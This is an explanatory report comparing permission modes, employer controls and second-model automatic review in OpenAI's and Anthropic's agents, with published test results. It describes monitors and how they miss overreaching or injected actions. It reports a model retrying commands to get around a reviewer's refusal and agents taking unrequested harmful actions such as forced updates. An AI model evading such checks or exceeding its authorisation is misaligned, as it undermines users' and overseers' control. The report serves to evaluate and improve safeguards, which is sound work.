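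OpenAI gave three reasons for the change. It can quickly fix problems in its own rules, developers can adjust the policy to their products, and users could one day adjust it too, "for example, to make it stricter in some areas". OpenAI didn't let users adjust the policy at launch and didn't explain why. The example suggests that OpenAI was more comfortable with users adding confirmations than removing them.

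Developers can also introduce mistakes when they write policies. A line such as "ask before anything important" leaves the model to decide what is important. OpenAI's published confirmation scores don't separately show how well the model follows policies that developers have changed. Google's developer tool similarly combines a built-in safety check with sample rules that developers can rewrite.

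Users have gained some control since March. By June 2026, users of the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser could write custom instructions for it, including "approval checkpoints" such as asking before it submits any form. OpenAI says the agent still can't download files or install extensions, and still pauses on sensitive sites. In September, OpenAI launched dots with Custom Rules. Users can also pause a dot at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

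The model may misread a checkpoint written in ordinary language or lose track of it during a long task. A switch in the settings is more dependable if the software around the model enforces it.

### ChatGPT's app permissions

ChatGPT's most detailed switches cover apps, which are connectors to services such as Gmail and Google Drive. As of September 2026, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings:

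- "Always ask": ChatGPT asks before it reads anything in the app or changes anything.
- "Allow read actions": ChatGPT reads freely but asks before making changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions": ChatGPT also makes low-risk changes without asking. Riskier ones may need confirmation, or ChatGPT may refuse them.
- "Allow all actions": ChatGPT does anything the app supports without asking.

OpenAI had used different names in July. A Malay edition of its guide for administrators, *Kawalan pentadbir, keselamatan dan pematuhan untuk pemalam dan aplikasi*, lists the options as "Always ask", "Any changes", "Important actions" and "Never ask". "Allow all actions" is a better name for the loosest setting than "Never ask" because it makes clear how much users are permitting, not just that they will be interrupted less.

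Not everyone sees all four options. People with personal accounts may get the permissions menu after they install a plugin, an add-on that can include apps. Employees whose company manages their ChatGPT workspace may instead see approval requests that follow the company's policy. The standard menu for a whole account or workspace leaves out "Allow all actions", which may appear only for a single app or connected account, so a user who wants to remove every confirmation normally has to do it app by app.

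A setting for one connected account overrides the general one. A freelancer with two Gmail accounts could choose "Always ask" for the one her clients write to and "Allow low-risk actions" for the other. Each choice stays in place until she selects "Default" for that account. If she later tightens the general setting, she should also check each account, because an account with its own looser setting won't change.

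Users can also change their permissions while answering a request. The approval card may offer "Allow once", "Allow low-risk actions" and "Always allow", and the last two apply to later actions as well. Someone in a hurry could accidentally grant lasting permission when asked about one calendar entry. OpenAI limits this risk by withholding "Always allow" when an employer manages the workspace, when ChatGPT made the connection available automatically, or when the action needs additional safety review. A saved approval doesn't override an employer's restrictions or OpenAI's own safety protections.

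### One email under each setting

Suppose a designer tells ChatGPT, "Email Ms Okafor the revised quote." ChatGPT has to find the client's address in Gmail, open the quote in Google Drive and send the message. The table shows what OpenAI's descriptions imply for each setting, if the designer applies it to both apps.

| Setting | Finding the address and the quote | Sending the email |
|---|---|---|
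| Always ask | Asks first | Asks first |
| Allow read actions | Goes ahead | Asks first |
| Allow low-risk actions | Goes ahead | Probably asks, but may refuse |
| Allow all actions | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

With "Always ask", the designer may have to answer separate questions about Gmail, Drive and sending for a one-line request. Only the last can show her the recipient and the finished text. The first two protect her privacy, which matters if the mailbox contains things she doesn't want ChatGPT to read.

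"Allow read actions" suits this errand best because she answers one question, while she can still catch a wrong address or an old version of the quote. With "Allow all actions", if her contacts include two people called Okafor, ChatGPT could send the quote to the wrong one before she knows it had to choose.

The "Allow low-risk actions" setting is the hardest to predict. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need additional review include sending an email and creating, editing or deleting a file or record. These cover most of what people do in an app, and OpenAI gives no examples of low-risk changes. A user who chooses this setting to avoid being asked about minor edits may still be asked.

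The result also depends on how ChatGPT reaches the mailbox. App permissions cover the Gmail app, but websites have their own approvals. Choosing "Always ask" for the app may therefore not apply when the agent opens Gmail in a browser, which Michael and Roesner saw ChatGPT's agent do freely.

The ChatGPT desktop app has three permission modes: the user approves requests for extra access, an automatic review approves them, or ChatGPT has full access to the computer's files and the internet. Only the first is available by default. Users must enable the others in the settings before they can select them from the menu, which makes it harder to choose full access by accident. The modes work together with separate settings for controlling individual programs. According to Techfinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?*, the riskiest combination is full access with permission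 to use any app.

### Claude in Chrome's three modes

Claude in Chrome used to have two permission modes, "Ask before acting" and "Act without asking". By 2 August 2026, Anthropic had renamed them "Manually approve" and "Skip all approvals" and added "Automatically approve" between them. In the new mode, Claude works without stopping at every step while a safety check reviews each action. If the check keeps blocking Claude, Claude goes back to asking the user about each step.

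By 30 August, automatic mode was the default in the newer side panel, which runs as a session of Anthropic's Cowork feature. At the time, Anthropic offered the panel to Max and Team subscribers and was about to extend it to the cheaper Pro plan. By 12 November, the panel was standard on every plan except Enterprise, where the employer has to turn it on. Most subscribers therefore start in automatic mode, although the panel keeps their choice if they switch to another mode.

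In August, Anthropic warned that automatic mode, the middle setting, used more of a subscriber's usage limit than the other modes because of the extra checking. This gave someone close to the limit a reason to skip the checks altogether. The November guide doesn't include the warning. OpenAI doesn't count its automatic checks of browser actions towards the usage limits of people signed in with a ChatGPT account, which is better, because a safer mode shouldn't use up more of the limit than a riskier one.

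Manual mode works differently in the two side panels. In the classic panel, the user approves a plan before Claude starts. In the newer panel, Claude may ask a clarifying question or two, then starts work and instead requests approval before each action. The user can answer "Allow all for this website", "Allow this time only" or "Deny". Claude therefore asks separately before sending an email, unless the user has already allowed everything on that site.

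Claude also asks for permission by site. On some websites, it needs approval for every action, and the user can allow one action, always allow actions on the site, or decline. Users can review and revoke their choices in the extension's settings, which also include a history of permissions. "Always allow" excludes protected actions such as downloads, but a user who grants it to a mail site so that Claude can file newsletters has also allowed Claude to send messages from that site. Separate permissions for reading, filing and sending would match users' intentions more closely.

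#### What skip mode leaves in place

Anthropic's statements about skip mode can't all be literally true. In one guide, Anthropic says that in this mode Claude doesn't pause to ask and "nothing checks its actions automatically", but also that permanent deletions and three other kinds of action need explicit permission in every mode, and that prohibitions such as the one on purchases always apply. In its instructions for administrators, Anthropic says that the extension and Claude's built-in browser both run "safety checks on every action".

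The most likely explanation is that Claude has learned to ask before certain actions, and that skip mode removes only the routine approvals and the separate safety check. If so, the protection depends on the model recognising the action, and nothing would catch a deletion it mistook for something else. Alternatively, the user's original request may count as explicit permission.

Either way, people should use skip mode only where a mistake would do very little harm, such as when comparing prices while logged out. An organisation that needs a firmer answer could have Claude permanently delete an unimportant email in skip mode and see whether it asks first. Anthropic could settle this by stating whether Claude asks for confirmation in each mode for each of the four kinds of action.

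### What employers can set

OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes two kinds of settings that employers can apply to Codex, which is mainly a coding agent but can also operate websites and desktop programs. "Requirements" are limits that employees can't relax, and "defaults" are starting settings that they can change within those limits.

Suppose an accounting firm wants its staff to use the agent on a few suppliers' websites. The firm can block all sites, then allow those few. It can let the agent download invoices from a supplier but not upload anything. If two rules conflict, the block applies. The agent may still ask an employee for approval on an allowed site. The firm can decide whether an ordinary approval of a site lasts for the agent's response to one message or for the whole conversation. It can also stop employees from saving "Always allow"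 and turn off automatic review for particular sites.

The system works through the firm's policies from top to bottom, and an administrator can make a policy stop the process. The policies below it then have no effect, even if one contains the general restrictions. An administrator who wrote a special policy for the sales team could accidentally exempt that team from a ban on banking sites. OpenAI lets administrators preview the result for a particular employee before saving, which would reveal the mistake.

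Employers can control which actions ChatGPT can take in an app, as well as when it asks for confirmation. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, an administrator can allow reading and turn off writing for apps that support it. This is stronger than requiring confirmation, because no employee can approve an action that ChatGPT can't take. The option "Disable new actions" is easy to misunderstand. It affects only actions that the app gains later, so an administrator who chooses it and changes nothing else leaves all the existing actions on.

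Companies can build workspace agents for their staff to share. The colleague who builds an agent decides when it asks for approval, subject to company policy. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, actions that change something need human approval by default, but the builder can alter that. People who use a colleague's agent should check what the builder chose, because their own app permissions apply to ordinary ChatGPT conversations, not to the shared agent.

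Anthropic gives employers fewer choices about Claude's individual actions. They can turn the extension on or off, list the sites Claude may or may not use, and, on Enterprise plans with custom roles, limit the extension to certain roles. The site lists also apply to Claude's built-in browser. If an employee types a blocked address there, the page opens, but Claude can't act on it. Employers must also turn on the connection to the 1Password password manager before Claude can use it to sign in. Anthropic's guide to these controls doesn't describe a way to forbid skip mode, though the separate settings for Cowork may have one. If employers can't forbid it, a short list of approved sites is the best protection, and Anthropic recommends starting with a restrictive list.

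Employers who do nothing get the developer's defaults, which vary. OpenAI generally leaves new apps off for Enterprise customers until an administrator has reviewed them. But it made dots available to eligible Enterprise workspaces from 18 November 2026 unless the administrator opted out. Anthropic turns on Claude in Chrome by default for most Team and Enterprise customers. It is odd to require a review for an app that links to one service but not for an agent that can work across many.

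### How much users should be able to change

The best argument for user control is that people know which of their own actions matter. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a ChatGPT user describes having to confirm every change to a task list in Notion, a note-taking and planning service. The changes are minor, such as a new status or estimate, and the user always approves them. The post proposes letting users grant permission for one kind of action, for selected pages, or for the next 30 minutes, while still requiring confirmation for destructive changes.

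Narrow permissions like these would be safer than the broad ones people otherwise choose. A 30-minute limit is particularly useful because the user doesn't have to remember to revoke the permission. Users can also make the agent ask more often. Someone who shares a bank card with a partner may want it to ask before every purchase, even one that most people would let through.

The argument for fixed limits is that many people loosen settings without understanding the risk. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced a developer mode that let ChatGPT use a wider range of outside tools, with prominent warnings. In *ChatGPT Developer Mode*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, Willison wrote of such warnings that "we all know how much attention people pay to those". He doubted that most people experimenting with these tools understood prompt injection. Yan's experiment also supports the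 argument, because people who set their own rules blocked fewer unwanted actions than people who approved each action.

Some risks also affect people who never agreed to them. Privacy International asked what happens to the data of a user's family or employer when an agent reads that user's email and calendar. A user can accept the risk of losing their own files, but can't accept on a colleague's behalf the risk of the agent sending that colleague's medical certificate to a stranger.

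Fixed limits also reduce what attackers can gain from text disguised as a user's instruction to stop asking for confirmation. For the same reason, permission settings should be stored where the agent can't change them. Claude's rule against changing permission settings without explicit permission helps, but only if Claude follows it.

These arguments mostly concern different actions, so there is little conflict between them. Users should be able to add confirmations anywhere, and to remove them for specific actions that are easy to reverse and affect only themselves, such as changing the status of a task. Large payments, permanent deletions and sharing other people's data are better candidates for limits that no user can remove. Developers should publish those limits so that people can tell which of their settings will take effect.

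ChatGPT Wallet currently has such a limit, a face or fingerprint check on every purchase. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that some retailers and service providers have also banned AI agents from their platforms. ChatGPT's settings can't override these bans, so even a user who has allowed everything may have to place the order personally.

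## Letting a second model approve routine actions

Users can choose automatic review, in which a second model answers the agent's requests for approval. Anthropic launched it for Claude Code in March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), and OpenAI added its version, Auto-review, to Codex a month later. Both companies have since extended the method from these coding agents to agents that operate browsers and desktop programs. Most published measurements still come from coding agents, so they cover typed commands more often than clicks.

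### How Codex handles a request

Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit the user's project but can't reach the internet or change files elsewhere. It needs approval to go beyond those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide for developers, describes what happens when it asks:

1. The agent requests an action that the sandbox blocks, such as a download.
2. The software sends the request to a reviewer, a second Codex agent, with a shortened record of the conversation and of relevant earlier actions.
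3. The reviewer weighs the likely effect of the action against the user's instructions and a written policy.
4. If the reviewer approves, the action runs. If it refuses, it returns a reason, and the agent must find a materially safer method or ask the user.
5. After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, the software stops the run.

Under the policy, the reviewer should block actions such as sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for passwords, and destroying data in ways that are hard to reverse. However, it can approve a high-risk action if the user has sufficiently authorised it (OpenAI, 2026, *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*). An instruction to delete the test database could therefore permit a deletion that the reviewer would block if the agent had proposed it unprompted.

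OpenAI uses a separate reviewer because training an agent to finish tasks encourages it to treat approvals as obstacles. The reviewer isn't responsible for finishing the task and doesn't see the agent's private reasoning.

Having a second model approve actions works best if the agent accepts a refusal. OpenAI tested this with office tasks that began just after the reviewer had refused an action. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, usually by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never tried to. In an updated version of the test, the rates were 7.3% for Sol and zero for Astra.

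Users can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer also checks the retry and can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of refusal. This is reasonable in a company that wants firm limits, but it could be maddening for someone working alone on their own files.

### From 720 questions to three

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and the other 720 needed approval. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

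With manual approval, users would have had to answer all 720 requests. With automatic review, they answered three, a 240-fold reduction. OpenAI rounds this to "roughly 200x", which is sensible because one more request would have lowered the factor to 180. The reviewer's approvals cut the number of requests reaching users from 720 to seven, and Codex's ability to recover from a refusal cut it to three.

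Anthropic reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions with automatic review than it did under the previous default. This figure is much smaller than OpenAI's, but the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better, because Anthropic measured working time across all use of the product, while OpenAI counted questions in one sample.

A 240-fold drop would be undesirable for many browser tasks. Codex's requests were often for mundane network connections or simple scripts, whereas a browsing agent with a good confirmation policy asks mainly about steps such as payments and messages. If an online order required two confirmations and only one in 240 reached the user, the user would be asked to confirm something once in every 120 orders. Automatic review is a good way to remove unnecessary questions, but users should still be asked the important ones.

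### What the test scores measure

OpenAI tested the reviewer on ordinary requests and on artificial cases that it should refuse.

| Test | What it contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests | Requests to leave the sandbox in OpenAI's own use of Codex, March 2026 | 99.1% approved |
| Overreaching | Artificial cases of unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations | 90.3% refused |
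| Prompt injection | Artificial attacks meant to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% refused |

The first score measures convenience. A reviewer that approved everything would score 100%, so the score is useful only alongside the other two. OpenAI compared the reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved. The reviewer refused 0.9% of them, but those refusals weren't necessarily mistakes, since users sometimes approve things they shouldn't.

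The injection score covers three kinds of attack. It fell to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues included other kinds, such as destructive deletions and data tampering. They explain that the reviewer mostly allowed the extra cases because the attacks weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with its decisions. That may be right for a programmer's scratch files, but a deleted email can matter a lot to the person who needed it.

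#### A 9.7% miss rate in practice

A score of 90.3% on overreaching means the reviewer misses 9.7% of those cases. How often those misses cause harm depends on how often the agent overreaches, which the test doesn't measure.

Suppose one reviewed request in 1,000 is seriously wrong. In 100,000 requests, there would be 100 such cases. The reviewer would refuse about 90 of them and miss about ten. If it refused 0.9% of all requests, or 900, about nine in ten refusals would stop something that wasn't seriously wrong. This is tolerable because Codex recovers from more than half of the reviewer's refusals without asking anyone.

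On the same assumption, someone whose agent made 20 reviewed requests a day would have a serious miss about every 17 months. A person who caught 13.6% of dangerous actions, the rate among Anthropic's paid testers, would let one through about every two months. This comparison is rough because the two catch rates come from different tests. A low rate per user can still be a problem for an employer, because a company with 1,000 such agents would have about two serious misses a day even with the reviewer.

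The calculation doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker can try again. If a hijacked agent could make 100 independent attempts against a reviewer that stops 99.3% of them, at least one would succeed about half the time. Codex's limit of three refusals in a row would reduce that chance to about 2% in a single run. OpenAI says the reviewer can be misled into approving commands it should refuse, and doesn't present automatic review as a security guarantee.

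### From commands to clicks

A sandbox makes it clear when the reviewer should step in, because the software can detect when a command needs the internet or a protected file. When an agent works on a screen and already has access to the mail program, the click that sends an email requires no new access for the software to detect.

At first, Codex's automatic reviewer could approve a new website for the browser, but each desktop program still needed the user's permission, which the user could save for later tasks. Codex might also ask before a sensitive action inside the program, and OpenAI advised users to stay present for payments and changes to account settings. OpenAI barred Codex from operating command-line programs or Codex itself through the screen, since either could let the agent bypass its security rules.

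Once a user has given Codex access to their mail program, it can send an email without review if the reviewer model only checks access to new websites and files. To cover clicks, the reviewer model needs a rule about what the action does, such as spending money or contacting another person.

#### The GPT-6 Astra results

By September 2026, OpenAI was also testing automatic review on computer use. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published the share of tasks in which each model caused unintended consequences. It had chosen the tasks to provoke mistakes, so the rates are much higher than users should expect in ordinary work.

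| Model | Without automatic review | With automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

The rate fell by about four fifths for Sol but only a quarter for Astra. Astra did better without review than Sol did with it. At least on these tasks, an organisation using Sol, the older model, would gain more from switching to Astra than from adding a reviewer, though it could do both.

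The improvement with Astra may be small because its remaining mistakes, such as misreading an ambiguous instruction, are also hard for a reviewer to recognise. Or the difference of 0.6 percentage points may be partly chance, which is hard to judge because the launch post doesn't give the number of tasks.

The improvement may not be entirely due to review, either. OpenAI labels the second set of results "w/ AutoReview", but describes the run as having additional security measures that it offers by default. These might include the written confirmation policy, which had already considerably reduced Sol's mistakes in similar workplace tests reported in the system card. The figures without review differ a little from those in the system card, probably because OpenAI used a simpler setup to test other companies' models. In that setup, without automatic review, Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 11.5%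 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 9.5%.

#### Review for dots

OpenAI adapted the reviewer's policy for dots. The adapted version is closer to what a browsing agent needs because OpenAI tested it on spending money and sending messages, as well as on data leaks, deletions and security changes.

To build the test, OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra edit records of its employees' dots so that an action was no longer allowed, for example by removing the part of a message in which the user gave permission. This is a good method because an edit can remove the authorisation without changing the agent's action, so the reviewer can't succeed just by recognising dangerous-looking actions. OpenAI made 30 cases for each of six kinds of problem. It also replayed 5,000 unedited requests to measure how often the reviewer blocked ordinary work.

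The reviewer generally did well, but was slightly weaker when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action. Many of the cases were deliberately borderline, so a perfect score wasn't realistic. Even so, 30 cases are too few to show that payments are safe, just as they would be in a confirmation test.

### Automatic mode in Claude

Anthropic says the safety check in Claude in Chrome's automatic mode looks for problems such as prompt injection and attempts to send private data elsewhere. If the check blocks an action, Claude tries a safer method or asks the user. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

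Anthropic's published error rates are for the equivalent mode in Claude Code, which reviews actions in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, where the model reasons about them at more length. Anthropic reported these results in March 2026:

| Cases | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
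| 52 real overreaching actions | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second stage removed nearly all the needless blocks but let through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic could have kept only the stricter first stage, but that would have blocked about one harmless action in 12. The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it is based on about nine missed cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%.

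Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of pages and files. This prevents Claude from persuading it to make a bad decision and keeps text injected into a page from reaching it directly. OpenAI's reviewer receives some of this material, so it has more facts but is also more exposed to misleading text. Hiding the page works well when a typed command shows what it will do. But a click at certain coordinates shows almost nothing about its effect, so a reviewer for a browsing agent needs some information from the page, which an attacker may control.

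#### How it compares with people

In the experiment where Anthropic's 1,053 testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, automatic mode blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while the testers rejected only six that it would have allowed. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the catch rate only slightly, to 89.6%. Unlike the testers, automatic mode did no worse late in a session.

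This is strong evidence that automatic review works better than a person clicking through many technical prompts, but not that it works better than a person reading an occasional, plainly worded question. Anthropic considers automatic mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but arguably a step back for those who review every action carefully.

Anthropic also examined real sessions, but only those that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. Users chose their own modes, though, and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

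#### Tests by outside companies

Anthropic hired two companies to attack automatic mode. The first, Apollo Research, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the reviewer, then Apollo tested it again with others that Anthropic hadn't seen. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, including some in a browser. With automatic mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models. Only 0.09% succeeded with no permission checks at all, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks. OpenAI's Auto-review made a bigger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, lowering the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

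Anthropic paid for the comparison and published it, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. Trajectory Labs used its own connection to the browser, so the results don't reflect the safeguards in either company's Chrome extension.

An independent test gave a much less favourable result. *Measuring the Permission Gate* used 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. The requests were for routine technical work, such as deleting old branches (separate versions of a project's code) and cancelling jobs on a server. According to besthub.dev's summary of the study, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, Claude Code took 253 actions. Automatic mode allowed 115 of the 142 that it should have blocked (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 that it should have allowed.

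The summary's percentages imply that 51 of the 115 misses never reached the reviewer. Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside a project without review, so the agent could make harmful changes there unchecked. The reviewer still missed 70% of the actions it did examine.

The study used deliberately ambiguous requests, and another Claude model, with some human checking, decided which actions went too far. Its 81% miss rate is therefore a poor estimate for ordinary use, and Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer. The study does show that a reviewer can recognise dangerous commands well but still be bad at deciding how much a vague request permits.

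### Preferences that nobody stated

Anthropic found the same weakness in its own tests. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. When one user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the reviewer treated this as permission for a forced update, which can overwrite earlier work. A reviewer could make the same mistake with a browsing agent asked to "sort out my subscriptions", by approving the cancellation of one the user wanted to keep.

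Better reviewers should make fewer mistakes of this kind, but they still won't account for a preference that the user has never expressed. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the healthcare technology company Garner Health, set automatic mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. He doesn't want Claude to "just act on my behalf" in his conversations with others. He would want to see an email first even if it was accurate, harmless and exactly what he had requested, and the reviewer had no basis for blocking one like that until he wrote the rule.

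Many consumer decisions depend on the user's preferences. If a user asks for a table for six on Friday, a reviewer should approve a booking at 21:30 because it is safe and within the request, even though that may be too late for a user with small children. A reviewer can check whether an agent is about to send data to the wrong company or delete files it was never asked to touch, but the user has to judge whether the booking time is suitable.

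A sensible design would have the second model check consequential actions before the user sees them, but still require the user's approval for purchases and personal messages. The second model could block an obviously wrong payment and pass a correct one to the user for approval. For frequent, reversible steps, such as opening a new shop's website to compare prices, the second model's approval is usually enough.

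Asking may also become less disruptive. In Codex, GPT-6 Astra can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes reasonable assumptions about minor matters but waits for a decision on consequential ones. The more often an agent can keep working while it waits, the less time a second model saves by answering for the user.

### Costs and complaints

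Each review takes time and computing power because another model has to read the request. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a customer asks why the reviewer accounted for far more activity than the models the team had chosen. The team's dashboard showed 12,092 turns in a month. The customer also asks whether the reviews counted towards paid usage and how to turn them off. Many turns don't necessarily mean a large bill, because a review may be much shorter than the work it checks, but the dashboard evidently didn't make that clear.

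OpenAI advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox so that common, safe actions don't need review. For example, they can allow a particular testing command, but shouldn't allow every Python command. This is better than making the reviewer more lenient, because it reduces the cost without weakening the check on unusual actions. In Claude Code, Anthropic no longer charges Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscribers for the reviewer's usage.

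Another drawback is that the reviewer can block harmless actions. At the payroll software company Gusto, about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May had included a refusal, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the reviewer is useful. False alarms alone could produce that figure. If the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, as in Anthropic's March test, about 10% of sessions with 26 such actions would contain at least one block. Gusto would have to examine the refusals to learn how many prevented harm. One of its engineers, Chad Kunsman, said the blocks he had seen made sense, but he still checks each action himself when he works on live systems.

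GPT-6 Astra also runs under separate monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. OpenAI acknowledges that its extra checks sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In a product built on OpenAI's API, the task stops, so the developer needs a way to save its progress and explain to the user what happened.
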